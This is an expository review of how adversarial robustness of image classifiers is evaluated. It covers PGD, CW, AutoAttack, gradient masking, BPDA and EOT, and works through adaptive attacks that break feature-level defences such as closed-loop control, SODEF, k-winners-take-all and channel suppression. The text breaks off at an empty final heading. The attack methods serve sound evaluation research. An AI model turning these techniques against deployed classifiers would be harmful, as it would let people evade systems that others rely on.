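# Adaptive attacks on feature-level defences, and the problem of modules that depend on batch statistics

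## How white-box robustness is measured, and what a module inside the network changes

An image classifier takes an image's pixels and returns a label. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer turns one array of numbers into another, using weights adjusted during training. The arrays between the input and the output are called hidden activations, or features. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a very small change to an image, often too small for a person to see, can make such a network return a wrong label. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made the Inception v3 classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

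Some defences clean the image before the network receives it, and others change how the network learns. Feature-level defences insert a module that corrects, masks, randomises or rebuilds the hidden activations before later layers use them. Because attackers compute gradients through this module, it can make their attacks fail without making the classifier any harder to fool. Researchers usually address this with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence under test, but if the attack is poorly designed, its failure is weak evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports circumventing all thirteen defences it examined from leading conferences, although the designers of almost all of them had already run adaptive attacks of their own.

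Some modules use averages over all the images in the current batch, so the label the network gives one image depends on the others.

### The worst case inside a bound

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and by how much. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the architecture, the weights, the gradients and the details of the defence. For randomised defences, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw.

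The attacker must usually keep some norm of the change below a limit. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may move by more than ε. A common choice for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many.

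Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into an objective that much later work uses. Let θ be the weights, L the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse), S the set of allowed changes, and E the average over images x with true labels y. Then

ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Attacking a network means solving the inner maximisation for a given image. Adversarial training means choosing θ to make the whole expression small, in practice by training on attacked images. If we count errors instead of the loss, the same expression gives the share of test images that an ideal attacker could break. The true robust accuracy is the remaining share, for which no allowed δ produces a wrong label.

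Nobody can compute that number by brute force. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and at ε = 8/255 most of them can take 17 different levels, so an attack can search only a tiny part of S. A successful attack proves that the model is not robust on that image, because it produces a misclassified picture. If the attack fails, either no adversarial example exists or the search missed it. Accuracy under attack is therefore at least as high as the true robust accuracy. Carlini and Wagner say that attacks give an upper bound on robustness and mathematical proofs give a lower one, and they add that the upper bound may be useless if the attack is weak.

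Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded against it on 100% of images.

### PGD, the CW attack and AutoAttack

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard way to search. For the ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the allowed set around the original image.
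2. Run the network on the current point, compute the loss for the true label, and backpropagate to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each component, and move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Clip each pixel so that it lies within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of iterations, and perhaps start again from other random points.

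In one line:

x_{t+1} = Proj( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

Because the attack takes the sign of the gradient, a gradient of 0.000001 moves a pixel as far as a gradient of 1,000, but a gradient of exactly zero does not move it.

PGD is a greedy search, so it may stop at a local peak of the loss. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better peaks, though isolated higher ones could exist. They tested ordinary networks, some of them adversarially trained, with no added module that reworks the features. Their results are a good reason to rely on PGD when gradients are informative, but weak evidence about networks whose gradients are uninformative.

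The CW attack, by Carlini and Wagner, asks a slightly different question: what is the smallest change that fools the model? It minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

where f is at or below zero exactly when the network gives the wrong label that the attacker wants. Of the seven versions of f that they tried, a margin between logits was the most effective. Logits are the raw class scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the wanted class, cut off at zero. A binary search finds a suitable weight c. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the one most common in earlier attacks, did worst, and the best and worst choices differed in quality by a factor of about three. Since the attack returns a distance for each image, anyone who wants a robust accuracy at a fixed ε has to count how many of those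 distances fall below it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other maximises the "difference of logits ratio" (DLR), a margin between logits divided by another difference between logits, so that multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change it. FAB looks for the smallest successful change to the image, much as the CW attack does. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the network's output scores but no gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

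Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. Even the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, which has held up better than most, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. The attacks within AutoAttack can also give very different results on the same model. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD but had 0.00% under the DLR version.

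Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own tuning. Their position is hard to dispute for feature-level modules, since a fixed set of attacks includes none designed for the module.

### Gradients that mislead

Gradient masking means that the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction although adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the way a defence is built, and they distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains an operation that has no useful derivative or is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients come from random choices at prediction time, so the attacker computes a gradient for one draw and the network then classifies with another. Vanishing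 or exploding gradients occur when a very long computation makes the product of derivatives too small or too large to use, as in a defence that feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and the seventh partially. Masking often leaves symptoms, such as accuracy that stays above zero even when the attacker may change the image without limit.

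It does not take a defence to produce it. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a US ballot is marked or blank. These were standard networks with nothing added, and yet the usual white-box attacks broke down on the convolutional ones. The cause lies in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With p_i for the probability of class i and z_i for its logit, that gradient is

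∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i · ∇ₓ z_i

When the network is very confident and right, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so every coefficient in the formula is close to zero. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, so small coefficients would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit arithmetic can round them to zero. One ballot image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which put the second probability at about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. That is below the range that 32-bit numbers represent at full precision, and the computation returned probabilities of exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient exactly zero. A similar-looking image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 gave a usable gradient.

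The effect on measured robustness was extreme. One ResNet-20's accuracy under a cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% at ε = 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255, and was still 64.4% at 255/255, where the attacker can replace the entire image. When the same attack used a margin between logits as its loss, accuracy fell to zero at all three bounds.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, found the same kind of error on standard benchmarks. One CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy on clean images kept 79.12% under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy. When they rescaled the logits, using the gap between the top two, before computing the same loss, 100 steps lowered accuracy to 40.12%, close to AutoAttack's 39.77%. This case is extreme, since the rescaling lowered accuracy by between about half a point and just over three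 points on the other CIFAR-10 models they tested under the ℓ∞ bound. It also misled nobody at the time, because the model's designers had reported 43.17%, according to Croce and Hein. But it shows how large an error the loss alone can cause.

### A module in the middle

Write a defended network as g(R(h(x))). Here h stands for the layers before the module, R for the module itself, and g for the layers after it. The base model, with the module switched off, is g(h(x)). Call the features u = h(x) and the module's output v = R(u). By the chain rule,

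∇ₓ L = J_h(x)ᵀ · J_R(u)ᵀ · ∇ᵥ L(g(v), y)

where J_h and J_R are Jacobians, tables of how much each output of a function changes with each of its inputs. Backpropagation evaluates this product from right to left, starting at the loss and ending at the pixels.

Any factor in the product can leave an attack without a useful gradient. In the ballot networks, the right-hand factor was zero, which made the whole product zero. A module that rounds features to whole numbers causes the same problem in the middle of the product, because rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so J_R is zero. But a change to the picture that pushes a feature over a rounding threshold still changes v and may change the label. A module that adds random noise can give a different v, and a different gradient, on every run. If R solves an optimisation problem by iteration, J_R is itself a product of many matrices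 and can vanish or explode even if the other factors are well behaved.

Deep-learning software lets a programmer detach a quantity, which means treating it as a constant during backpropagation. If the code for R detaches a mean or a mask that depends on x, the software returns a J_R with terms missing, and PGD still runs without an error message. A white-box attacker is free to edit the code and put the terms back.

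Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defence, including R, whenever it is differentiable from end to end. Computing adversarial examples on the base model g(h(x)), which omits R, and feeding them to the defended network only tests whether attacks on one model carry over to another.

For modules without a useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker picks a differentiable stand-in R̃ with R̃(u) ≈ R(u), runs the real module forward, and uses the stand-in only for the gradient:

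∇ₓ L ≈ J_h(x)ᵀ · J_R̃(u)ᵀ · ∇ᵥ L(g(v), y), with v = R(u)

If the module returns something close to its input, as a denoiser does, the identity function can serve as the stand-in and J_R̃ drops out. Each step is less accurate, so the attack often needs more steps. Keeping the real module in the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another. They also note that BPDA can help with a module that is already differentiable, if following its true gradient works poorly.

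For random modules the tool is expectation over transformation, or EOT. Let f_r be the network with its randomness fixed at the draw r. Then

∇ₓ E_r[ f_r(x) ] = E_r[ ∇ₓ f_r(x) ] ≈ (1/n) · ( ∇ₓ f_{r1}(x) + … + ∇ₓ f_{rn}(x) )

The attacker averages the gradient over n independent draws and steps along the average, whose sampling error shrinks as n grows. Croce and Hein used 20 draws per step when they ran AutoAttack's PGD variants on randomised defences. If a module is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine EOT with BPDA. To attack defences with long inner loops, Athalye and colleagues changed variables so that they searched only among inputs the loop would leave unchanged, and no gradient had to pass through the loop.

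### Batch statistics and running statistics

All of this treats the network as a function of one picture. One very common layer breaks that assumption in one of its two modes. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling the activations inside a network so that each has mean zero and variance one, which speeds up training considerably. In an image network the layer treats each channel (one map of features) separately and computes

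x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + a small constant)

The question is where μ and σ² come from. In training mode they are batch statistics: the mean and variance of that channel over every position in every image of the current batch. In evaluation mode the layer uses running statistics, which training has accumulated by a moving average,

μ_run ← λ · μ_run + (1 − λ) · μ_batch

and likewise for the variance. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used software library, gives a default "momentum" of 0.1, which is the weight 1 − λ on the newest batch. Once training is over these numbers stay fixed, and the layer becomes a simple linear map that treats each image separately. Ioffe and Szegedy chose this on purpose. At prediction time they wanted the output to "depend only on the input, deterministically".

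When a layer normalises with batch statistics, the other images in the batch can change the sign of its output for a given image. Suppose a channel holds a single number per image, and the image of interest has the value 3. In a batch with three others at 1, 2 and 2, the mean is 2 and the variance 0.5, so the layer outputs about +1.41. If the others are at 5, 4 and 4, the mean is 4 and the variance is still 0.5, so the output is about −1.41. If the next operation is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it keeps the feature in the first batch and removes it in the second, even though the image is the same. As Wu and Johnson (2021) note in *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm*, the output depends on how the samples are grouped into batches.

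Networks usually make predictions in evaluation mode, but they may still use batch statistics instead of running statistics. PyTorch's normalisation layer has an option to keep no running estimates and use batch statistics in evaluation mode too. A custom module that computes its own means and standard deviations also keeps doing so in evaluation mode unless its programmer has written an alternative.

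Batch statistics change the gradient too. In training mode, Ioffe and Szegedy's derivative of the loss ℓ with respect to one activation x_i, in a batch of m, has three terms:

∂ℓ/∂x_i = (∂ℓ/∂x̂_i) / √(σ² + a small constant) + (∂ℓ/∂σ²) · 2(x_i − μ)/m + (∂ℓ/∂μ) · 1/m

The first term is the direct effect. The others arise because x_i also shifts the mean and variance, which affect the normalised value of every image in the batch. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up when they computed the normalisation outside the gradient step. An attacker who leaves these terms out only gets a somewhat wrong direction. In a batch of 100, changing one image moves the mean by a hundredth of that change, so each of the other images matters little individually, but together those 99 images account for 99% of the mean.

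An ordinary classifier in evaluation mode is a function f(x) of one image. A network that uses batch statistics at prediction time is a function f(x; B), where B is the rest of the batch. The robust objective, the upper-bound argument and PGD all assume f(x). For f(x; B), whether x + δ is an adversarial example depends on B. One can maximise the loss over δ with B held fixed, average over many choices of B, or let the attacker choose B as well, and the resulting quantities need not be close. The defence fixes the distribution of the random draw r in EOT, but B has no distribution until someone specifies where the other images come from.

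The ordinary way of running PGD hides the difference. For speed, evaluation code usually attacks a whole batch at once: it adds up the losses of all the images and backpropagates once. With f(x) this is harmless, because the loss of image j does not contain image i, and each image receives exactly its own gradient. With f(x; B) the gradient that reaches image i is

∇ L_i + Σ_{j≠i} ∇ L_j, all taken with respect to x_i

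so part of each step goes into raising the losses of other images, while those images are moving as well. The resulting accuracy describes a batch in which the attacker has altered every picture jointly. An adversarial example saved from that batch and run again among clean images may get its correct label back.

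## Deterministic corrections of activations: closed-loop control, neural ODE layers and k-winners-take-all

Many feature-level modules use neither batch statistics nor randomness. They process each image separately, so the defended network is an ordinary function f(x) of one image and PGD applies unchanged. Researchers have still overestimated the robustness of such modules, sometimes by tens of percentage points, because of how they ran their attacks.

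In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that run some iterative computation while classifying an image. The nine include two of the three modules in this section, closed-loop control and a neural ODE layer. For all nine, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and four were less robust than their own base models.

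### Closed-loop control

Chen, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, treat a neural network as a system that evolves over time, with each layer as one time step. A small change to the image then resembles a small error in the starting position of a moving object, which can grow as the object travels. Engineers handle such errors with feedback: they measure how far the object has strayed and push it back. The defence does this with activations, adding an offset d_t to the activations a_t before the next layer F_t uses them:

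a_{t+1} = F_t(a_t + d_t)

A controller needs a reference path, and for a new image nobody knows the correct activations. Chen and colleagues assume instead that the activations of clean images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full array. They take 5,000 clean training images and learn such a surface at five points in the network, counting the input. In the linear version, principal component analysis finds the directions in which clean activations vary most, and the reconstruction map E_t projects onto them. In the nonlinear version, E_t is a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and expands it again. The distance between an activation and its reconstruction measures how far it has strayed. For each new image the defence looks for the offsets that minimise

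Σ_t ( ‖E_t(a_t + d_t) − (a_t + d_t)‖² + c · ‖d_t‖² )

where c is a small weight that discourages large offsets. This inner optimisation works as follows.

1. Set all offsets to zero.
2. Run the image through the network and add up the objective over the layers.
3. Backpropagate the objective to get its gradient with respect to every offset.
4. Adjust the offsets by one gradient step and return to step 2, for between 5 and 50 rounds.
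5. Run the network with the final offsets and return its label.

On CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-20 had 0% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. The linear version of the defence raised this to 50%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92% to 88%. At 4/255 and 8/255, the defended accuracy under PGD was 31% and 11%. Under the CW attack, it was 75%, 75% and 76% at the three bounds. The likely reason it did not fall at larger bounds is that the CW attack looks for the smallest change that fools the base model, so a larger bound does not help it. Its images lie just beyond the base model's decision boundary, and a slight correction moves them back across it.

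These attacks targeted the base model, and Chen and colleagues then gave the resulting images to the defended network. They thought an attacker who knew the defence could do little better, even with access to the network and all the reconstruction maps, as their threat model allows. They held that a harmful change must give zero reconstruction error at every layer, so that the controller makes no correction. They also argued that gradient methods could not be relied on to find such a change, and that the alternative, a grid search backwards through the layers, would take an extremely large amount of computation.

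Neither reason holds up. An attacker needs a wrong label and does not care whether the offsets are zero. Chen and colleagues' own error analysis shows where to look for one. Split the change to the image into a part δ∥ along the surface and a part δ⊥ at right angles to it. In the simplest case they analyse, with linear layers that preserve lengths, the squared error left after t layers is

(c/(1+c))^{2t} · ‖δ⊥‖² + ‖δ∥‖²

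With small c the first term almost disappears, but the controller does not change the second. The defence works if adversarial changes lie mostly at right angles to the surface, as Chen and colleagues assume. That may well be true of changes computed on the base model, but an attacker who knows about the controller has a strong incentive to use directions along the surface instead.

They tried one attack of this kind, an existing method that searches for adversarial images along a learned data surface, and accuracy stayed between 78% and 82%. Their explanation is that a change invisible at the input drifts off the surface in later layers, where the controller can correct it. But other researchers had designed that attack against a defence that acts only on the input. Tramèr and colleagues say researchers often make this mistake, reusing an "adaptive" attack that defeated an earlier defence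 without working out how to change it for the new one.

### Treating the offsets as constants

No trained models were public, so Croce and colleagues trained their own ResNet-20 and searched for settings that the original paper did not document. Their version had 89.1% accuracy on clean images. They concentrated on ε = 2/255, the bound with the strongest PGD result. When they transferred PGD images from the base model to the defended network, its accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 0% for the base model. This is well short of the reported 50%, but it still shows the apparent benefit.

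They then attacked the defence itself. At every PGD step they ran the whole inner optimisation to get the real offsets, then backpropagated only through the final run of the network, treating the offsets as constants. This is a form of BPDA, which uses the real module in the forward pass and an approximation for the gradient. With the same 20 steps, accuracy fell from 34.5% to 9.5%. Auto-PGD (APGD), the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, lowered it to 5.6%.

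The attack ignores the fact that the offsets themselves depend on the image. The linear version shows why this does so little harm. Suppose the controller corrects one layer by itself. Let P be the projection onto the directions that principal component analysis kept, and Q = I − P the projection onto the rest. Chen and colleagues derive the best offset in closed form:

d* = −Q a / (1 + c)

The corrected activation is a + d*, and its Jacobian with respect to a is P + (c/(1+c)) · Q. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the corrected activation, then

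- the true gradient with respect to a is P g + (c/(1+c)) · Q g;
- the gradient with the offset held constant is g, which equals P g + Q g.

The two gradients agree exactly in the directions that the controller lets through. Take two features, of which the controller keeps the first, with c = 0.001 and g = (3, 4). The true gradient is about (3, 0.004) and the attacker's is (3, 4). The controller will erase nearly all of the attacker's change to the second feature, but the attacker's gradient is correct for the first. The inner product of the two gradients is ‖P g‖² + (c/(1+c)) · ‖Q g‖², which is never negative, so a small step in these features along the attacker's gradient does not lower the loss to first order. There is no such guarantee for a nonlinear network with several controlled layers and an attack that keeps only the signs of pixel gradients. Still, the example shows how a gradient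 with missing terms can be good enough for an attack, provided the attacker recomputes the offsets at each step.

*Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) later extended the method. Its main results assume an "oblivious" attacker, who knows the base model but not the controller. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, the controller raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, from 48.72% to 66.61%. In an appendix, where the attacker could use the controller too, the same model's accuracy rose only from 48.72% to 48.77%. Two larger networks gained 0.65 and 0.30 points in the same test. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable because the appendix uses different autoencoders, trained on attacked images, but if anything that should have helped the defence.

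### A neural ODE layer

A residual layer computes z + f(z), which amounts to one step of motion in the direction f(z). A neural ODE layer replaces the single step with continuous motion. It starts from the features z(0) = h(x), follows the differential equation

dz/dt = f(z)

for an integration time T, and passes z(T) to the final layer. A numerical solver carries out the motion in many small steps.

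*Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) presents SODEF, a defence that uses such a layer to shrink adversarial changes. An equilibrium is a point z* where f(z*) = 0, so the motion stops. The paper defines it as stable if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian of f at z* have negative real parts, in which case nearby points flow back towards it. For example, if dz/dt = −(z − z*) in one dimension, the gap between z and z* after time T is e^{−T} times its initial size, so less than 1% of it remains at T = 5.

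To get this behaviour, Kang and colleagues add penalties during training. One keeps f small at the features of the training images, so they lie near equilibria. The others push the diagonal entries of the Jacobian below zero and make each larger in magnitude than the rest of its row combined, which is enough to give all eigenvalues negative real parts. Kang and colleagues also fix the final layer so that the class directions point as far apart as possible.

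The protection is only local. Kang and colleagues prove that if the features fill an open region continuously, no continuous f can make almost all of them stable equilibria. If an attacker moves z(0) into the neighbourhood of another class's equilibrium, the flow carries the features the rest of the way.

The layer also makes failed attacks difficult to interpret. In the one-dimensional example, the derivative of z(T) with respect to z(0) is e^{−T}, so the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the perturbation. A gradient attack may fail because the layer removed the harmful change, or because it left a gradient too small or too inaccurate to follow.

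Kang and colleagues' experiments contain several signs of the second problem. On CIFAR-100, they varied T and ran AutoAttack under the ℓ2 norm. Accuracy under attack was 4.33% at T = 6, 30.66% at T = 7 and 78.80% at T = 8, while clean accuracy stayed near 88%. Nearly all of the jump came from higher accuracy under the two gradient attacks based on PGD. At T = 1, accuracy was already 84.67% under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but only 2% under the full AutoAttack. Square Attack was therefore too weak here to test whether the later gains were real.

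In another experiment they attached SODEF to a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues report these accuracies at ε = 8/255:

| Attack | TRADES network | With SODEF |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.48% | 85.18% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 56.08% | 70.90% |
| APGD, DLR loss | 53.70% | 64.15% |
| FAB | 54.18% | 82.92% |
| Square Attack | 59.12% | 62.21% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 53.69% | 57.76% |

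Square Attack is the weakest of the four on the TRADES network but the strongest on SODEF. An attacker with full access to the weights should not do worse than one who sees only output scores, so the gradients through the ODE layer were probably poor. Kang and colleagues also found, on a different SODEF model, that transferred images did more damage than direct attacks. PGD images made against the defence itself left 55.59% accuracy, while those made against a ResNet-18 without an ODE layer and transferred to SODEF left 34%. They mention gradient masking as a possible cause.

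### Transferring images that nobody has changed

If the gradients through a module are poor, an obvious remedy is to compute adversarial examples on the base model and transfer them. Kang and colleagues ran this test for the TRADES network, using AutoAttack to generate the images, but it did not expose the problem. Croce and colleagues traced the failure to AutoAttack's default of returning the original image whenever the model already misclassifies it or the attack finds no adversarial example.

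Leaving an image unchanged when the attack fails is sensible for measuring the attacked model, since the image counts as a failure for the attacker either way, but it ruins a transfer test. The TRADES network classifies about 85% of clean images correctly and about 54% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack changes only about 31% of the images. The remaining 69% reach the defended network untouched. They include every image that the base model still classified correctly under attack, and the defended network will classify nearly all of these correctly if its added module hardly affects clean accuracy. The measured accuracy can therefore hardly fall below the base model's robust accuracy, even if the module makes the network less robust.

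When AutoAttack does change an image, it stops once the base model gives a wrong label, without increasing the model's confidence in that label. Like the CW images in the closed-loop experiments, the changed images may therefore lie so close to the decision boundary that any small alteration of the features restores the correct label.

Croce and colleagues fixed the test by keeping every perturbed image, whether or not it fooled the base model. They ran APGD on the TRADES network for 100 steps from every clean image, using three different losses, and counted SODEF as fooled on an image if any of the resulting versions fooled it. An image that raises the base model's loss without changing its prediction can still fool SODEF. On 1,000 test images, the TRADES network alone had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. SODEF had 60.9% when they transferred AutoAttack's output and 52.2% when they transferred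 the APGD images. Under the ℓ2 norm, the corresponding figures were 59.1%, 66.8% and 58.2%.

So the claimed gain of about four points, from 53.69% to 57.76%, became a loss of 1.7 points. The results show no sign of a benefit. They don't firmly establish that SODEF does harm, because the loss is only 17 images out of 1,000, though the ℓ2 result also suggests harm. The 52.2% is only an upper bound, from an attack that never used a gradient through the ODE layer. An attack designed for that layer, perhaps one that ran it for a shorter T when computing gradients, might well lower the figure.

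The same mistake affected the results of Mao and colleagues, whose defence alters the input image at prediction time. They reported 67.79% accuracy on transferred AutoAttack images but 63.83% under the CW attack alone. AutoAttack should rarely be four points weaker than a single attack. Croce and colleagues reproduced the gap and closed it by making APGD return its worst image for every input. The same mistake may also affect Chen and colleagues' oblivious results for adversarially trained networks. If they used AutoAttack's default output, roughly half the images in their 66.61% result were clean pictures that the base model had already classified correctly.

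### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, deliberately make gradients hard to use, which the modules above do as a side effect. They replace each ReLU with a function that keeps the k largest activations of the whole layer and sets the others to zero. A sparsity ratio γ sets k as a fraction of the layer's size, so γ = 0.1 keeps one activation in ten.

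With k = 2, the layer turns (0.90, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10) into (0.90, 0.50, 0, 0). Raising the third value by 0.02 changes the output to (0.90, 0, 0.51, 0). The next layer multiplies each feature by its own column of weights, so swapping the second feature for the third makes its input jump, however small the change that caused the swap. ReLU causes no such jumps because a feature is already at zero when ReLU switches it off.

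Almost every image lies between jumps, where the gradient exists. It is "undefined", as Xiao and colleagues describe it, only at the jumps themselves. As long as the set of winners in every layer stays the same, the network is a linear function and backpropagation computes its slope correctly, but this slope holds only inside a tiny region. Xiao and colleagues prove that, for a layer with random weights, widening the layer reduces the change in input direction needed to alter the set of winners. A smaller γ also makes the jumps larger.

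Tramèr and colleagues plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest along a random direction, and found plateaus separated by abrupt jumps, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. A PGD step usually crosses many of these jumps, so the slope at its starting point gives little indication of the loss at the end. Extra steps don't solve this. When they ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original evaluation's 40, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

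Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail too. They knew of no smooth function that approximates the network, and they argued that even if one existed for a single layer, its errors would build up over many layers until the gradient was useless. This argument applies to an attacker who replaces the activation function layer by layer. An attacker can also leave the network as it is and smooth the loss over a neighbourhood of the image. Add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to the image x, and define

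L_σ(x) = E_η [ L(x + η) ]

Even if L jumps, L_σ is smooth, and its gradient can be written without any derivative of L:

∇L_σ(x) = (1/σ²) · E_η [ η · L(x + η) ]

The attacker draws noise in pairs, η and −η, and compares the loss when each is added to the input. Averaging over the pairs smooths out individual jumps and gives the trend of the loss across the neighbourhood. The calculation resembles EOT, but the attacker has to supply the randomness because k-winners-take-all is deterministic.

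Tramèr and colleagues based their attack on this idea. They took 100 steps, each using 20,000 random perturbations with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attack bound, for a total of two million evaluations per image. They describe the method as estimating gradients from finite differences, but their printed formula averages backpropagated gradients at the perturbed points. The two methods are not equivalent on a function with jumps. On a staircase, the gradient is zero on every step, so its average is also zero, but comparing the heights of two distant points gives the slope. The plateaus of a k-winners-take-all network are tilted rather than flat, so averaged gradients can still carry some information. Whichever version they ran, the attack's success does not depend on the accuracy of the estimate, because the adversarial images fool the real network.

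They attacked two ResNet-18 networks released by Xiao and colleagues, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1% to 0% for the normally trained network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The second result is more damaging because adversarial training without the module gives real robustness, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' network. If masked gradients make the training attack fail, the network trains on images that are barely adversarial and learns little from them.

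Xiao and colleagues also ran a black-box transfer attack, using adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. They considered this the strongest black-box attack available. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, since two networks with the same architecture can develop very different internal features when they start from different random weights. They estimate that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, which makes them nearly useless for refuting a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also criticizes the original tests, for omitting a black-box attacker who has the training data and can query the defended network. Such an attacker needs no gradients, and can compare the network's outputs at points far enough apart that the jumps don't hide the overall trend.

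## Learned feature masks: channel suppression and feature separation

K-winners-take-all selects activations by size alone. Other modules use a small extra network, trained jointly with the classifier, to score each image's features, then suppress or repair those with low scores. Designers usually combine such modules with adversarial training, so the base model is already fairly robust. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 typically keeps 42% to 47% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The modules add only a few percentage points, and using a different attack or choosing a different training epoch can easily shift the result by as much.

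These plug-in blocks go back to feature denoising, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019. A small change to the pixels can grow into a much larger disturbance in the feature maps, so they inserted blocks that average each position's features with those of similar positions, and trained the blocks with the rest of the network. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding such blocks to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 44.11% to 44.57%.

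### Suppressing channels

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) compares the channels that clean and adversarial images activate near the end of a network. Adversarial images often activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely use, and adversarial training only partly corrected this. The paper's module, CAS, reweights the channels as follows.

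1. Average each channel over all positions, which gives one number per channel.
2. Feed these numbers to an auxiliary classifier, a single linear layer with one weight for each pair of channel and class.
3. Take the weights of the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts, and multiply each channel of the feature map by its weight.
4. Pass the result to the next layer.

In training, step 3 uses the weights of the true class instead. With S modules in the network, the training loss is

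L = CE(final output, y) + (β/S) · Σ CE(auxiliary output s, y)

where CE is cross-entropy and β sets how much the auxiliary classifiers count. Nothing in the module is random.

A tiny change to the image almost never changes the class that the auxiliary classifier predicts, so the gradient of a loss on the final output alone treats the channel weights as constants. An attacker using that gradient can't tell how to make the module pick the wrong weights, although doing so may be the easiest way to fool the network. Bai and colleagues therefore attacked the joint loss L, whose auxiliary terms provide this information. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD on this loss was 48.88%, compared with 46.50% for the base model. Under AutoAttack it was 44.74%, compared with 41.90%.

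Other results in the same paper are harder to believe. With TRADES training, CAS had 67.17% accuracy under the CW attack, far above the base model's 50.90%. Bai and colleagues attribute this to wider margins between classes. But AutoAttack reduced the same network to 48.38%, less than a percentage point above the base model's 47.46%. More than a quarter of the images the network classified correctly under the CW attack therefore had adversarial examples within the bound. NAttack, a black-box attack with a similar margin objective, left the standard CAS network at 83.32%, nearly twice its accuracy under AutoAttack.

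### Masks from gradients

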